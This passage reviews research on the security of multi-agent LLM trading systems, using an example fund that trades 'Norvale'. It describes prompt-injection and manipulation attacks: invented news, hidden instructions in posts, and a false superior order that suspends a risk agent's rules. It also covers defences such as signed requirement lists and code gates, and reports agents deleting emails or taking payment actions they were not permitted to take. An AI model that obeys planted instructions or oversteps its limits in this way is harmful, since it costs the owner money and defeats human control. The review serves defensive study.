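Besides a common blind spot, self-checking may also add so little because a model that has already checked its work while solving a problem has few errors left that it can find. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of the answers from Qwen3 models, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

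*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared pairs of reviews of programs, tutorials and presentation scripts containing 150 planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the material, according to the experiment's logs.

- Two reviews by fresh copies of Claude found 42.7% of the errors.
- One review by a fresh copy of Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%.

The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, scored no higher than Claude reviewing its own work, even though it came from another company. Asking Claude to review the material again in the same session produced worse results than a single review by a fresh copy.

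Song's results need confirmation. The records of Claude's reviews lack the model's original output, and other combinations of the same reviews gave lower totals, as low as 44.7% for mixed pairs and 30.0% for pairs of Claude reviews. The errors were also inserted deliberately, which may make them easier for Claude to spot than its own accidental mistakes. A different model also raises false alarms of its own. About 9% of the outside reviewers' false alarms seemed to come from gaps in their knowledge, mostly claims that a feature or tool did not exist. A risk agent trained on older data might similarly reject a true report about a newly listed company.

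Other studies also leave it unclear whether a second model helps because it is different or because it is better. In *PROVE* (2026), which uses questions about medical images, models scored 0.821 when checking another model's answers and 0.726 when checking their own, where guessing gives 0.5. But GPT-5.4 scored 0.801 when checking its own answers, while the other models scored only about 0.65 when checking theirs. *Multi-Agent Relay Thinking* (2026) reports 72.4% accuracy for a mixed team and 64.8% to 70.2% for teams in which one model plays all three roles. The mixed team answered only 11 more of the 500 questions correctly than the best single-model team.

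*Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), however, found no noticeable benefit from mixing models in teams that wrote code, screened job applicants or reviewed scientific papers. For example, the agents still overlooked similar security flaws. Those agents worked together and could adopt one another's views, while the reviewers in Song's experiment worked separately, which may partly explain the different results.

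Changing the method can also reduce shared errors. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) had models turn programming tasks into formal specifications, which state exactly what a program must do. Among pairs in which both specifications were wrong, those written in the same formal language were wrong in the same way 25.2% of the time on one set of tasks and 10.1% on another. For pairs written in different languages, the rates were 21.9% and 5.7%. A fund could try something similar by having one agent extract Norvale's debt from the balance sheet and another estimate it from interest payments and borrowing rates. The estimate would be rougher, but it would expose a thousandfold error.

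Some of the support for using different evidence comes from studies that were not designed to compare checkers. Singh and Pawar's gates let through far fewer false figures than their end check, but the gates had other advantages besides reference values. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, accuracy fell much less when only one agent received false information and the others still had the true version. Ji recommends giving each agent different evidence and tools, but the experiment did not test this.

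The best choice probably depends on which mistake the fund wants to catch. A copy of the analyst's model can expose a forged Norvale order if only the copy receives the company's announcement to the stock exchange. But it may still misread the debt table in the filing exactly as the analyst did. A different model, or a program that doesn't depend on reading the heading, has a better chance of catching that error.

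## Losing or altering a limit between agents

A checker with its own evidence and a different model can still approve a bad order if it applies the wrong limit. Suppose the fund's owner tells the first agent, "No more than 5% in one stock unless hedged." A position is hedged if the fund also holds something that gains when the stock falls, such as put options, which give the right to sell shares at a fixed price. The first agent passes the instruction on in a summary, which is all the risk agent reads.

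| Wording in the summary | What changed | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| "Maximum 5% in any one stock" | The exception is gone | The fund holds 7% in Norvale, fully hedged, and the risk agent sells shares the owner wanted to keep |
| "Aim to keep single stocks to around 5%" | The rule has become advice | The trader puts an unhedged 7.5% into Norvale and cites a strong opportunity |
| "No more than 8% in one stock unless hedged" | The number is higher | The same unhedged 7.5% passes as within the limit |

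All three versions of the limit read well, and a risk agent could apply any of them without error. If an analyst unknowingly passes on a false figure, someone can still check it against the company's filing, but the limit can be checked only against the owner's instruction, which in many pipelines only the first agent sees.

An agent may change a limit by accident while shortening a message, or an attacker may change it on purpose. Stating the limit explicitly and checking orders against it can help with accidental changes. Protecting against an attacker also requires proof that nobody has altered the text.

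### What agents lose without an attacker

Li and Wang (2026), in *Governance at the Boundary*, measured the accidental loss of limits in a bank's checks on its customers, such as comparing their names with sanctions lists. They generated 100 variants of five cases and tested a single agent, a pipeline that passed each case from intake to research to decision, and an orchestrator agent that divided each case among subagents. Agents in the pipeline and the orchestrator's team received written summaries from one another but never saw one another's tool results.

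The table shows how many of the relevant facts that agents found were lost before reaching the agent that needed them. It covers cases in which a fact had to cross two handoffs in the team arrangements.

| Model | Single agent | Pipeline | Orchestrator with subagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 of 16 (0%) | 9 of 16 (56%) | 22 of 26 (85%) |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 of 27 (0%) | 1 of 30 (3%) | 1 of 18 (6%) |

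The single agent's loss rate is 0% because it has no handoffs where facts could be lost. With the Qwen model, the orchestrator's team found more facts than the single agent, but only 4 of its 26 facts remained after the handoffs.

The omissions led to opposite mistakes. In one case, a warning about a hidden owner was missing, and the team failed to refer the case to a human. In another, a customer shared a name with a politically exposed person but had a different date of birth and nationality. The summary left out these differences, and the team referred an innocent customer. Losing "unless hedged" resembles the second mistake, because the missing words would have allowed an exception.

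The 85% figure comes from 26 facts and a single mid-sized model. Only 8 of 596 runs completed the task, followed the critical rules and made the right referral decision, so the experiment is weak evidence about teams that usually do their job. Li and Wang also searched the handoffs for fixed markers, so a correct paraphrase may have counted as a loss.

GPT-4.1 mini's low rates suggest that better models write better summaries, but better models can also lose restrictions when the word limit is tight. *Facts Without Rules* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) uses 36 scenarios in which a transcript contains both facts and restrictions on their use, for example that a detail is for the scheduler only. A judge model scored how well the handoff preserved each, from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully preserved). With a 25-word limit on the handoff, three models scored at least 0.97 for facts but only 0.56 to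 0.69 for restrictions. Their restriction scores were 0.71 to 0.92 with a 40-word limit and at least 0.88 in the baseline handoffs, which had no such strict limit. A flagship model scored only 0.53 for restrictions under the 25-word limit.

Wang, Goyal and colleagues also varied how firmly the restriction was worded. GPT-5-mini disclosed the protected detail in 44 of 48 outputs with no restriction, in 35 with the vague phrase "use discretion", and in only 2 when the text stated that the detail was confidential. The study tested limits on disclosure rather than on trades, but if trader agents respond similarly, "aim to keep single stocks to around 5%" would restrain them only a little more than no limit at all.

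A single agent can lose a limit even without a handoff. When a session grows too long for the model, software often replaces the earlier conversation with a summary. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete any until told to. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before the conversation was summarized. Afterwards, it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the instruction. In larger tests, summaries kept an average of 17% of such instructions. Storing the instructions separately and adding them back after each summary raised this to more than 90%. A trader agent that runs for weeks could lose the 5% limit in the same way.

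### A signed list of requirements

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Safe*, tested a handoff designed to guard against accidents and tampering. In their pipeline, only the orchestrator reads the user's request. Two worker agents each propose values for their own part of the decision, and a merger agent combines the proposals. The 48 requests describe invented cases of computer access, finance approval and supplier registration. Each request asks for three settings and contains two binding requirements, plus preferences that conflict with one of them.

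That requirement always involves both workers. In a trading version, one worker might choose the size of the Norvale position and the other its hedge, so neither could tell alone whether the order met the owner's limit.

The orchestrator wrote its handoff as free text, as a structured form with an entry for each requirement, or as a signed list. The signed list works as follows:

1. The orchestrator copies each requirement word for word from the request and adds a condition that a program can test. For the owner's limit, the condition would be "holding is at most 5%, or hedged is true".
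2. Ordinary code discards any entry whose quotation does not appear in the request or whose condition is invalid.
3. The code signs the finished list with a secret key that no model ever sees. The signature is a string calculated from the list and the key, so a change to the list makes the signature invalid.
4. When the list arrives, code verifies the signature. If the list has changed, the system stops before the workers begin.
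5. Code tests the merger's decision against every condition. If the decision fails, the merger gets one chance to correct it. If the corrected decision also fails, the system refuses to act.

If the merger proposed an unhedged 7.5% position in Norvale, both parts of the condition would be false and the code would return the decision for correction, but it would accept a hedged 7.5% position.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues ran every request under five conditions, which they call threats:

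- nothing interferes
- a relay agent shortens the handoff to at most 120 words
- an attacker alters the requirement between agents
- one worker receives a false report that the requirement has changed
- the merger receives a false report that the requirement is optional

They also tested an unsigned version of the list and a structured handoff with a language model as the final checker. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B, a small model, made a final decision that broke at least one of the original requirements.

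| Condition | Free text | Structured | Structured, model checker | Unsigned list, code check | Signed list, code check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interference | 62.5% | 56.2% | 18.8% | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| Shortened handoff | 75.0% | 56.2% | 16.7% | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| Altered requirement | 91.7% | 91.7% | 52.1% | 79.2% | 0% |
| Worker misled | 75.0% | 64.6% | 16.7% | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| Merger misled | 60.4% | 52.1% | 18.8% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

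Across the three attacks, the rate of unsafe decisions fell from 69.4% with the structured handoff to 9.0% with the signed list. Much of this improvement came from the code check, because the unsigned list did as well as the signed one when nobody altered the requirement. When an attacker did alter it, the code enforced the altered version if the list was unsigned, and 79.2% of decisions were unsafe, compared with none for the signed list. This difference follows from how signatures work.

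The signed list did not help Qwen3-8B meet every requirement more often. Without interference, the model did so in 43.8% of runs with either the structured handoff or the signed list. With the signed list, it refused to act in another 39.6% of runs. When an attacker altered the requirement, the system refused to act in 97.9% of runs and never met every requirement. These refusals would protect a fund from the altered limit, but an attacker could also trigger them to stop the fund from trading.

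### Code and a model checking the same decisions

Chen, Zhu and colleagues compared code with a model checker by having both examine the same decisions. Of 61 decisions that broke a requirement in runs where false reports misled a worker or the merger, the code caught 48 (78.7%) and the model caught 36 (59.0%). On 28 sound decisions from runs without an attack, the code raised 12 fewer false alarms than the model. They tried only one set of instructions for the model checker, so a better prompt or a stronger model might narrow the gap.

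In this design, the code misses a violation only when the list of requirements is wrong. Without interference, Qwen3-8B's lists included 85.1% of the true requirements, but only 70.4% of their entries were correct. The most common error was treating a preference as binding, which made the system refuse decisions the user would have accepted. When the researchers supplied perfect lists, the system made no unsafe decisions under any of the five conditions, and the share of acceptable decisions without interference rose from 43.8% to 60.4%.

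Without interference, two other small models had less to gain from the code check. With a structured handoff, gpt-oss-20b made unsafe decisions in 2.8% of runs and gemma-4-12b in 8.3%. The signed list raised these rates to 11.1% and 16.7%, because the orchestrator had miscopied some requirements, which the code then enforced, or left others out. Chen, Zhu and colleagues did not test whether these increases could be due to chance. When an attacker altered the requirement, however, the two models made unsafe decisions in 83.3% and 100% of runs with structured handoffs, and in none with signed lists.

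The signed list also made gpt-oss-20b less useful. Its share of acceptable decisions was 28.7 percentage points lower than with the structured handoff, mainly because the orchestrator produced no usable list for 8 of 36 requests. In three of those cases, the software could not read the output format, a problem a builder could probably fix.

GPT-5.6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, made no unsafe decisions with structured handoffs when nothing interfered or when a worker received a false report, but it followed the altered requirement in 7 of 12 runs. That sample is very small, and Chen, Zhu and colleagues did not test any flagship model. The requests were much simpler than a fund's mandate, with three settings, two requirements and conditions that a program could always test. For capable models, these results support signing more as a defence against tampering than as a way to prevent limits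 from being lost.

### When the list is wrong before anyone signs it

A signature shows that a list has not changed since it was signed, but not that the list was correct. Chen, Zhu and colleagues tested this weakness by letting misleading text reach the orchestrator before it wrote the list.

| Model | Unsafe decisions without the attack | Unsafe decisions with the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.6% | 37.5% |
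| gpt-oss-20b | 11.1% | 63.9% |
| gemma-4-12b | 16.7% | 97.2% |

Every unsafe decision under this attack came from a list that was already corrupt when the code signed it. Requiring exact quotations did not prevent this, because the orchestrator can quote a sentence accurately even if the owner never wrote it.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues propose another gate between writing the list and signing it. Its most useful rule compares the list with the request and blocks signing if any binding sentence in the request has no valid entry in the list. They applied the gate to the recorded runs of all three models, and it stopped all 76 unsafe decisions that the attack had caused.

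The gate also refused many requests when there was no attack: 45.8% with Qwen3-8B, 11.1% with gpt-oss-20b and 22.2% with gemma-4-12b. These figures overstate the harm to users. Of the 22 requests refused with Qwen3-8B, 7 would have led to unsafe decisions and 11 had already ended without a decision. Only 4 would have ended well, so the refusals reduced acceptable decisions by 8.3 percentage points. The reduction was 2.8 points with gpt-oss-20b, and there was none with gemma-4-12b.

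The gate's perfect record against the attack is a best case, because its designers knew the attack's fixed templates and based some of the gate's rules on them. They did not test the gate against an attacker who adapts.

A fund can avoid part of this problem because its main limits rarely change. A person could write "5% unless hedged" as a condition once, have a colleague check it, and store it where the agents can't edit it. No model would need to extract the limit for each order. Xia and colleagues warn that using a language model to translate written policy into executable limits adds unpredictability to a layer that should always behave the same way. One-off instructions, such as a ban on buying Norvale before Thursday's results, would still need someone to translate them and someone to confirm the translation.

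### Deciding permission outside the models

The agents can still discuss a limit in their own words if a control outside their conversation determines what they may do. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) found that a misled validator agent caused no unauthorised action in 60 test tasks when a policy outside the models determined permission.

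It also matters whether the system uses the original instruction or a copy passed between agents. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MasDrift*, gave agents 600 harmless office tasks, 90 of them in finance. In one task, the agents had to validate supplier payments and prepare them in a batch, but issue none until the user approved, even though they had access to the tool that issues payments. A single agent took a forbidden action in at most 1% of tasks, compared with 2.7% for teams with one level of supervisor agents and 19.8% for teams with three levels. The deeper teams also had more agents and more handoffs, so the number of levels may not be the only cause.

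Xu, Zhang and colleagues then compared two defences. In the first, each agent passed a statement of its permissions to the next, and the system blocked so much necessary work that task completion fell by up to 36.3 percentage points. The second checked every pending action against the user's original request. It reduced forbidden actions with every model tested and lowered completion by 1.6 points overall.

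For the owner's limit, a gate in ordinary code could apply this rule to every Norvale purchase:

(shares held after the purchase − shares covered by put options) × price ÷ value of the fund ≤ 5%

If the fund would hold 3,000 shares at $50 and has put options covering 1,000 of them, the result is 2,000 × $50 ÷ $2 million, or exactly 5%, and the order passes. Without the options, the result is 7.5%, and the gate rejects the order. The share and option counts must come from the broker's records, not from the trader agent. The formula excludes only the shares that the options cover, but "hedged" in the owner's sentence might instead mean that the options must cover every share. A person has to choose between these meanings before code can apply the limit.

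This gate would stop the unhedged purchases that the softened rule and the higher number allowed, but not the needless sale caused by the missing exception, because a sale reduces the holding and so cannot exceed a maximum. To catch the needless sale, the fund would also need to compare the agents' reasons for selling with the owner's full instruction.

Some trading systems already keep their limits in code. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) describes an agent for prediction markets, where people trade contracts on future events. Before the agent sends an order, code checks it against caps on trade size, total exposure and exposure to any single event. The code also records why it rejects an order, so a supervisor can see which limit applied.

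But a limit in code is ineffective if orders can bypass it. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (2026), a paper on agents that trade options, describes a system whose code contains limits on the value and quantity of an order. The functions that validate option orders never call these limits, so nothing caps those orders. The owner of the Norvale fund could check for a similar fault by sending a test order for 3,000 unhedged shares through a simulated account and seeing whether the gate refuses it.

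## Attacks on each role and on four team structures

A gate in code can stop a purchase that takes Norvale above 5% of the fund, but it will pass a smaller purchase even if a forged story prompted it or an attacker rewrote an agent's instructions. In a study published in August 2026, Na and colleagues measured how often such attacks change a team's final decision. They attacked each role in a copy of the TradingAgents design, and then the analysts in teams with four different structures.

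Each trading day, a test produced a separate decision to buy, sell or hold each of five assets: Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia, Tesla and Bitcoin. A full test covered the 61 New York trading days from January to March 2026, for a total of 305 decisions. The models' training data ends before that period.

### Two attackers and five attacks

The outsider can plant content on the web and the insider can tamper with an agent's text, but neither can change the models, the tools or the code that connects the agents.

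Na and colleagues matched each attack to what the role reads:

- For the news analyst, the attacker replaces 10% of the retrieved articles with invented stories.
- For the social media analyst, the attacker adds hidden instructions to 10% of the posts and leaves the visible text alone.
- One of the two researchers gets instructions to argue for the attacker's choice whatever the data show.
- The trader gets instructions to do the opposite of what the evidence suggests.
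- The risk manager's input begins with a false order from a superior, which suspends the risk rules and calls for the attacker's choice.

As before, the attack success rate excludes decisions that already matched the attacker's target. Without an attack, the team made 305 decisions: 122 to buy, 103 to hold and 80 to sell. An attacker who wanted purchases therefore had 183 decisions to change, and one who wanted sales had 225. An attack meant to cause a sale counts as a failure if it only changes a purchase to a hold.

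| Role attacked | Attack | Success when the target was to sell | Success when the target was to buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| News analyst | Invented articles | 21.8% | 19.1% |
| Social media analyst | Hidden instructions | 29.8% | 24.0% |
| Researcher | One-sided persuasion | 41.9% | 53.3% |
| Trader | Reversed objective | 18.0% | 13.8% |
| Risk manager | False order from a superior | 95.5% | 98.9% |

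Small differences in this table mean little. When Na and colleagues repeated the tests three times on 50 of the 305 decisions, the success rates of the attacks on roles varied with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. The attack on the risk manager still had the highest rate every time.

Invented articles and hidden instructions did not differ significantly in how well they worked. Wang and Saxena point out that a filter that looks for hidden instructions will miss an invented article, because the article contains only plausible news. A fund that relies on such a filter would still be vulnerable to invented articles, which work about as well as the attack the filter blocks.

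Attacks also succeeded more often when they pushed the team toward the trade it already favored. Without an attack, the team sold Tesla on 45 of the 61 days and never bought it. Invented good news turned 4.9% of the Tesla decisions into purchases, while invented bad news turned 56.2% of the 16 decisions that were not already sales into sales. For Nvidia, which the team usually bought, good news succeeded in 40% of cases and bad news in 14%.

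When the attacker was trying to trigger purchases, the success rate rose from 19.1% with 10% of the articles replaced by false ones to 28.4% with 40%, but only to 30.6% with 80%. Na and colleagues conclude that even an attacker who controls nearly the whole input stream does less damage than one who reaches the risk manager. This overstates what they tested, because the attacker controlled most of the news but none of the prices, company accounts or social media posts. The other analysts' genuine reports may explain why the rate levelled off.

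The invented articles also kept the sentiment scores of the articles they replaced, so a glowing story about Norvale could have a neutral score. A program that compared each article's text with its score might flag the mismatch, but a more careful forger would change the score too.

### Why these rates do not rank the roles

Na and colleagues warn against concluding that the risk manager is the weakest role and the trader the strongest, because the attack and the attacker's access changed along with the role. The risk manager received an order that named the desired decision, while the news analyst received some false articles among many real ones, from an attacker who had no access to the system.

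The attacked roles also differed in which agents came after them. A misled news analyst's report still had to get past the researchers, the trader and the risk manager, whereas no agent reviewed the risk manager's decision. The trader's rate may be low only because an uncompromised risk manager rejected its reversed proposals, but Na and colleagues did not isolate this effect.

Attacks on the trader also faced a harder test, because they had to reverse the team's decision completely, from buying to selling or from selling to buying. The trader's altered instructions called for the opposite of the normal decision, and holding has no opposite, so the calculation leaves out all days on which the team would have held. The other attacks could also succeed by turning a hold into a trade, which is probably easier.

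*SoK* (2026), a review of security in multi-agent systems, recommends that researchers state which parts of a design vary between the systems they compare, since one change can alter communication, authority and oversight together. To rank the roles, a researcher would have to send the same false message to each one and repeat the test with the agents in a different order. If the trader made the final decision and the risk manager came before it, the rates for those two roles might well be reversed.

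### A risk manager with the last word

In the published TradingAgents design, the risk agents debate and a separate fund manager decides. In the team that Na and colleagues tested, the risk manager did both jobs. When the false order arrived, the work of the analysts, researchers and trader made almost no difference. When the target was a purchase, the attack succeeded 181 of 183 times.

The result supports a narrow rule that an agent that applies the safety limits should not also issue the final order unless another check follows. It doesn't show that risk managers are easy to fool in general, or that a fund would be safer without a risk manager.

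If the trader had the last word instead, the risk manager could only advise, a danger that *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) also describes. A risk manager that can only accept or refuse orders, followed by a gate in code, avoids both problems. A false message could then make the risk manager approve a bad proposal from the trader, but it could not make the fund buy Norvale when the trader had proposed nothing. The gate would still enforce the 5% limit. But an attacker could make the risk manager refuse every sale, so the fund would need to alert a person when refusals pile up. Na and colleagues did not test this arrangement.

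### Four ways to combine three analysts

For the second set of tests, Na and colleagues reduced the team to three analysts, who covered the market, social media and the news. The attacker always targeted an analyst, and the tests differed only in how the team combined the three reports.

Suppose the news analyst has read a forged story about Norvale and recommends buying, while the other two recommend holding.

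- In the central structure, one decision agent reads all three reports at once and weighs them.
- In the linear structure, the analysts work one after another and pass their findings along before the final decision.
- With peer revision, each analyst rewrites its report after reading the other two, and the team then averages the revised reports.
- With a majority vote, there is no decision agent, and the choice of at least two analysts wins.

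The structures come from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), but Na and colleagues use two of the names differently. They call the majority vote "decentralized" and peer revision "hybrid". In the earlier study, decentralized agents exchange messages directly, and a hybrid team adds such exchanges to central control. Results for "decentralized" and "hybrid" teams are therefore not directly comparable between the two studies.

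The table shows the success rates with GPT-4.1 as the main model. The market analyst received altered instructions, and the other two received planted content.

| Analyst attacked | Target | Majority vote | Peer revision | Linear | Central |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | Sell | 0.7% | 1.7% | 5.2% | 5.6% |
| Social media | Sell | 1.6% | 4.1% | 10.5% | 21.0% |
| Market | Sell | 0.3% | 7.4% | 24.0% | 55.7% |
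| News | Buy | 44.2% | 14.2% | 41.6% | 23.6% |
| Social media | Buy | 51.2% | 28.1% | 44.8% | 33.2% |
| Market | Buy | 9.5% | 45.1% | 57.8% | 61.6% |

When the attack aimed for a sell decision, the majority vote was almost immune and the central structure was the most vulnerable. When it aimed for a buy decision, planted content succeeded against the majority vote about half the time, and peer revision resisted it best.

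These tests never attacked the decision agent. Judging by the results for the risk manager, an attacker who could reach it would probably do far better than the table suggests. The voting structure has no decision agent, which may be a bigger advantage than any shown in the table. But the program that counts the votes would need protection.

### A score for how much of a false signal survives

After seeing the results, Na and colleagues proposed the Adversarial Signal Preservation Score to summarise them:

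score = 1 / (1 + *k*) × (1 − *p*)

Here *k* is the number of extra stages that combine reports before the decision, and *p* is 1 if the team votes and 0 if it doesn't. A higher score means more of the false signal should survive. The central structure has no extra stage, so its score is 1. The linear structure has one, which gives 1/2, and peer revision has two, which gives 1/3. A team that votes scores 0 for any *k*.

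The formula assumes that each extra stage dilutes a false report, as mixing it with honest reports would, and that a vote discards a false minority completely. The results include examples of both assumptions failing.

With GPT-4.1 and purchases as the target, the vote was the structure most vulnerable to planted news and posts, although it should have been the safest. With Qwen3-235B, the other main model, invented bad news succeeded in 29.0% of cases with peer revision and 16.7% with the central structure. Analysts who read the false report apparently repeated it in their revisions, so the revision stage spread the story.

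In the third failure, Na and colleagues told Qwen's market analyst to push for purchases, but the teams with peer revision and the linear structure bought less often overall than they had without the attack. The attack success rate doesn't show this because it excludes days on which the team would have bought anyway. Suppose a team normally buys on 60 days in 100. An attack turns 20 of the other 40 days into purchases but also turns 25 of the 60 purchases into holds. Its success rate is 50%, but the team now buys on 55 days.

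The four structures' attack success rates, averaged over all attacks, correlate with the score at 0.85 for GPT-4.1 and 0.88 for Qwen. But each correlation uses only four points, and Na and colleagues wrote the score's formula after they had the data. Across the 240 combinations of model, structure, attack, target and asset, the rank correlation is only 0.18. The score reasonably describes the average pattern, but a builder should not use it to choose a structure.

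Findings on ordinary errors are also mixed. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) found that errors spread quickly through teams with a central hub and more slowly where agents communicate without one. Kim, Gu and colleagues, however, report that central coordination limited error amplification to 4.4 times, compared with 17.2 times when agents worked independently. They credit the coordinator with catching errors before it combined the results. A hub can spread a mistake to everyone or stop it, depending on whether it checks what it receives. *Contagion on the Trading Floor* similarly found that suitable coordinator instructions can dampen false signals.

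### One false vote among three

Suppose an attacker controls the news analyst's vote and wants the fund to buy Norvale. Without the attack, the news analyst would have voted to hold.

| Market analyst | Social media analyst | Result without the attack | Result with a false vote to buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Hold | Hold | Hold |
| Buy | Hold | Hold | Buy |
| Buy | Sell | No majority | Buy |

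The two honest analysts override the false vote to buy when they agree on another choice. If they split and one of them wants to buy, the false vote creates a majority for buying.

With GPT-4.1, at least one honest analyst had already voted to buy on 44.6% of the days that the attacker needed to change, nearly the same as the 44.2% success rate of the invented news articles. Votes to sell must have been much rarer, because the team sold on only one of the 305 occasions without an attack. A false vote to sell therefore almost never coincided with an honest one, and attacks that pushed the team to sell succeeded at most 1.6% of the time.

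The strong protection against false sales thus came partly from the model's tendency not to sell. The team held on 293 of the 305 occasions (96%). A fund whose analysts recommended sales more often might not have the same protection.

With two of the three analysts attacked, the success rate of planted content rose to 68.7%, from 44.2% for news alone and 51.2% for social media alone. Two votes are always a majority, so the rate would have been 100% if both analysts had voted for the target every time. Altered instructions were less reliable because the altered agents often failed to vote for the target. The success rate of this attack rose only from 9.5% with one analyst to 12.9% with two.

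Computer scientists have studied such thresholds since the 1980s under the name Byzantine fault tolerance, which concerns groups where some members may lie. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) sets out the basic limit for votes that count only final answers. Once more than half the voters give the same false answer, the count looks the same as if that answer were right. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) tests a method that combines scores from several evaluators. With eight honest evaluators, the method withstood up to six false ones but failed against seven.

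The trading team failed with only one false vote in three because its honest members disagreed. Differences in wording can also split the honest vote. *SMSR* (2026) describes votes in which the honest answers differ only in wording while the false answers are nearly identical, so the false minority wins. In one trial, the attack succeeded 93.3% of the time when the program counted answers by wording. When it counted them by meaning, the rate was 37.8% over 30 repetitions. A trading team avoids the wording problem by restricting votes to buy, sell or hold.

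The older guarantees also assume that the number of false participants is fixed and that others can verify their behaviour. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) explains that language model agents meet neither condition. Their answers vary from run to run, and one attack can spread to more agents. A forged Norvale story that reaches both a news site and Reddit might change two votes, even if the attacker never had access to the system.

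False participants can also do harm by keeping a group from reaching a decision. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), one to four false agents joined eight honest ones that were trying to settle on a common answer. The false agents rarely made the group accept an invalid answer, and mostly kept it from agreeing at all. If a trading team can't agree, the fund could keep shares it urgently needs to sell.

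### Compared with a single agent

Na and colleagues also attacked a single agent that had the same main model and inputs as the teams. They made this comparison only for attacks meant to cause purchases. The table shows success rates averaged over the three attacks.

| Structure | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 70.2% | 87.9% |
| Central | 39.5% | 82.2% |
| Linear | 48.1% | 65.0% |
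| Peer revision | 29.1% | 70.5% |
| Majority vote | 35.0% | 60.1% |

Every team did better than the single agent, although the central structure hardly helped with Qwen. The Qwen figures are less certain because its decision was already to buy on most days without any attack, which left only 45 to 106 decisions in each team for the attacker to change.

Part of the teams' advantage follows from how the test worked. One of the three attacks altered the instructions of a single agent, which was one of three analysts in a team but the whole system in the single-agent comparison. An attacker who can choose which agent to alter would choose the one that makes the final decision, and the teams' advantage might then disappear. The comparison is fairer for planted web content, because an outsider can't choose which agent reads it.

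Hagag and colleagues found the opposite for a different threat, a malicious user who asks agents to carry out harmful tasks. Teams were more vulnerable than single agents in most of the arrangements they tried. With GPT-4o, a single agent completed 10% of the harmful browser tasks, while a central agent with four specialists completed 31%. In programming tasks, a single agent completed 9.4% and a chain of specialists completed 42.5%.

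The two findings are compatible. In the tests by Hagag and colleagues, an agent had to recognise that a task was harmful, and splitting the task hid its purpose from the specialists. In the trading tests, the harm came from false evidence, and splitting the sources kept most agents from seeing it. A trading team could therefore be better than a single agent at resisting a forged article, but easier to misuse for market manipulation. The strength of the model also matters, since GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks in any arrangement.

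### Changed decisions and lost money

A changed decision does not always lose the fund money. Na and colleagues calculated losses with a simple backtest that started with $100,000 and invested either all of it or none of it in one asset. A decision to buy had no effect if the portfolio was already invested, and a decision to sell had no effect if it held only cash.

Suppose an attack turns a hold into a purchase of Norvale. If the portfolio already owns Norvale, nothing changes. If it holds cash, the team buys at $50. If the price is $48.50 when the team next sells, the portfolio loses 3%, or $3,000, and if the price is $51.50, it gains $3,000. Each of these three cases counts as one successful attack.

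Na and colleagues measured the effect of a single successful attack by replacing one day's decision with the one made under attack and rerunning the backtest. The table combines attacks meant to cause a purchase with those meant to cause a sale.

| Role attacked | Success rate | Average change per attempt | Median change per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 47.6% | −$60 | $0 |
| Risk manager | 97.2% | −$43 | $0 |
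| Social media analyst | 26.9% | −$30 | $0 |
| News analyst | 20.5% | +$4 | $0 |
| Trader | 15.9% | +$40 | −$85 |

The attack on the risk manager changed about twice as many decisions as the attack on the researcher but cost less on average. The attack on the trader made money on average because a few days with large gains outweighed the more common losses, but the median successful attack lost $85. These averages are tiny compared with $100,000 and could easily change in another quarter.

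An attack that continues for three months can cost much more. The next table shows each GPT-4.1 team's return minus the return from buying and holding the same assets, in percentage points. The planted content was meant to prompt purchases.

| Structure | No attack | Invented articles | Hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | +12.27 | +0.27 | −0.11 |
| Peer revision | +6.31 | +3.10 | −0.15 |
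| Central | +5.37 | +1.37 | +3.92 |
| Linear | +4.62 | −0.40 | +0.29 |

The voting team had the best return without an attack, but its return also fell the most under attack. Invented articles changed its decisions only slightly more often than the linear team's (44.2% against 41.6%), but lowered its return by 12.01 points, compared with 5.02 for the linear team.

The likely reason is that the voting team rarely traded. It made 11 decisions to buy and one to sell across all five assets, so it probably kept most of its money in cash, which beats buying and holding when prices fall. Under attack, it bought and then held, since it almost never voted to sell, and its return ended up close to that of buying and holding. In a quarter when prices rose, the same attack might have increased its profit, although the attacker would have controlled just as many decisions.

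Low losses can also hide bad decisions. In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) fed fake news to two trading agents during a one-month backtest. The first agent, which chose its own tools and steps, returned 11.59% with genuine news and 5.26% with the fake news added. The second, which followed a fixed sequence of steps, returned 5.83% with fake news and never fell as much as 1% from a peak. Yan and colleagues caution that manipulated stories still drove this agent's decisions. It had only 27% of its money invested on average, compared with 69% for the first agent under attack, so its mistakes put less money at risk. They also report no run of the second agent without fake news, so the attack's effect on its return is unknown.

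The fund's loss is also a poor guide to the attacker's profit. Someone who bets against Norvale before spreading a false story profits if enough funds sell, even if each fund loses little. Backtests can't capture this because their orders don't move prices. Wang and Saxena simulated a market in which orders move the price and 400 agents reacted to news the way real models had. One fake headline crashed the price in every run.

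### Older models and famous companies

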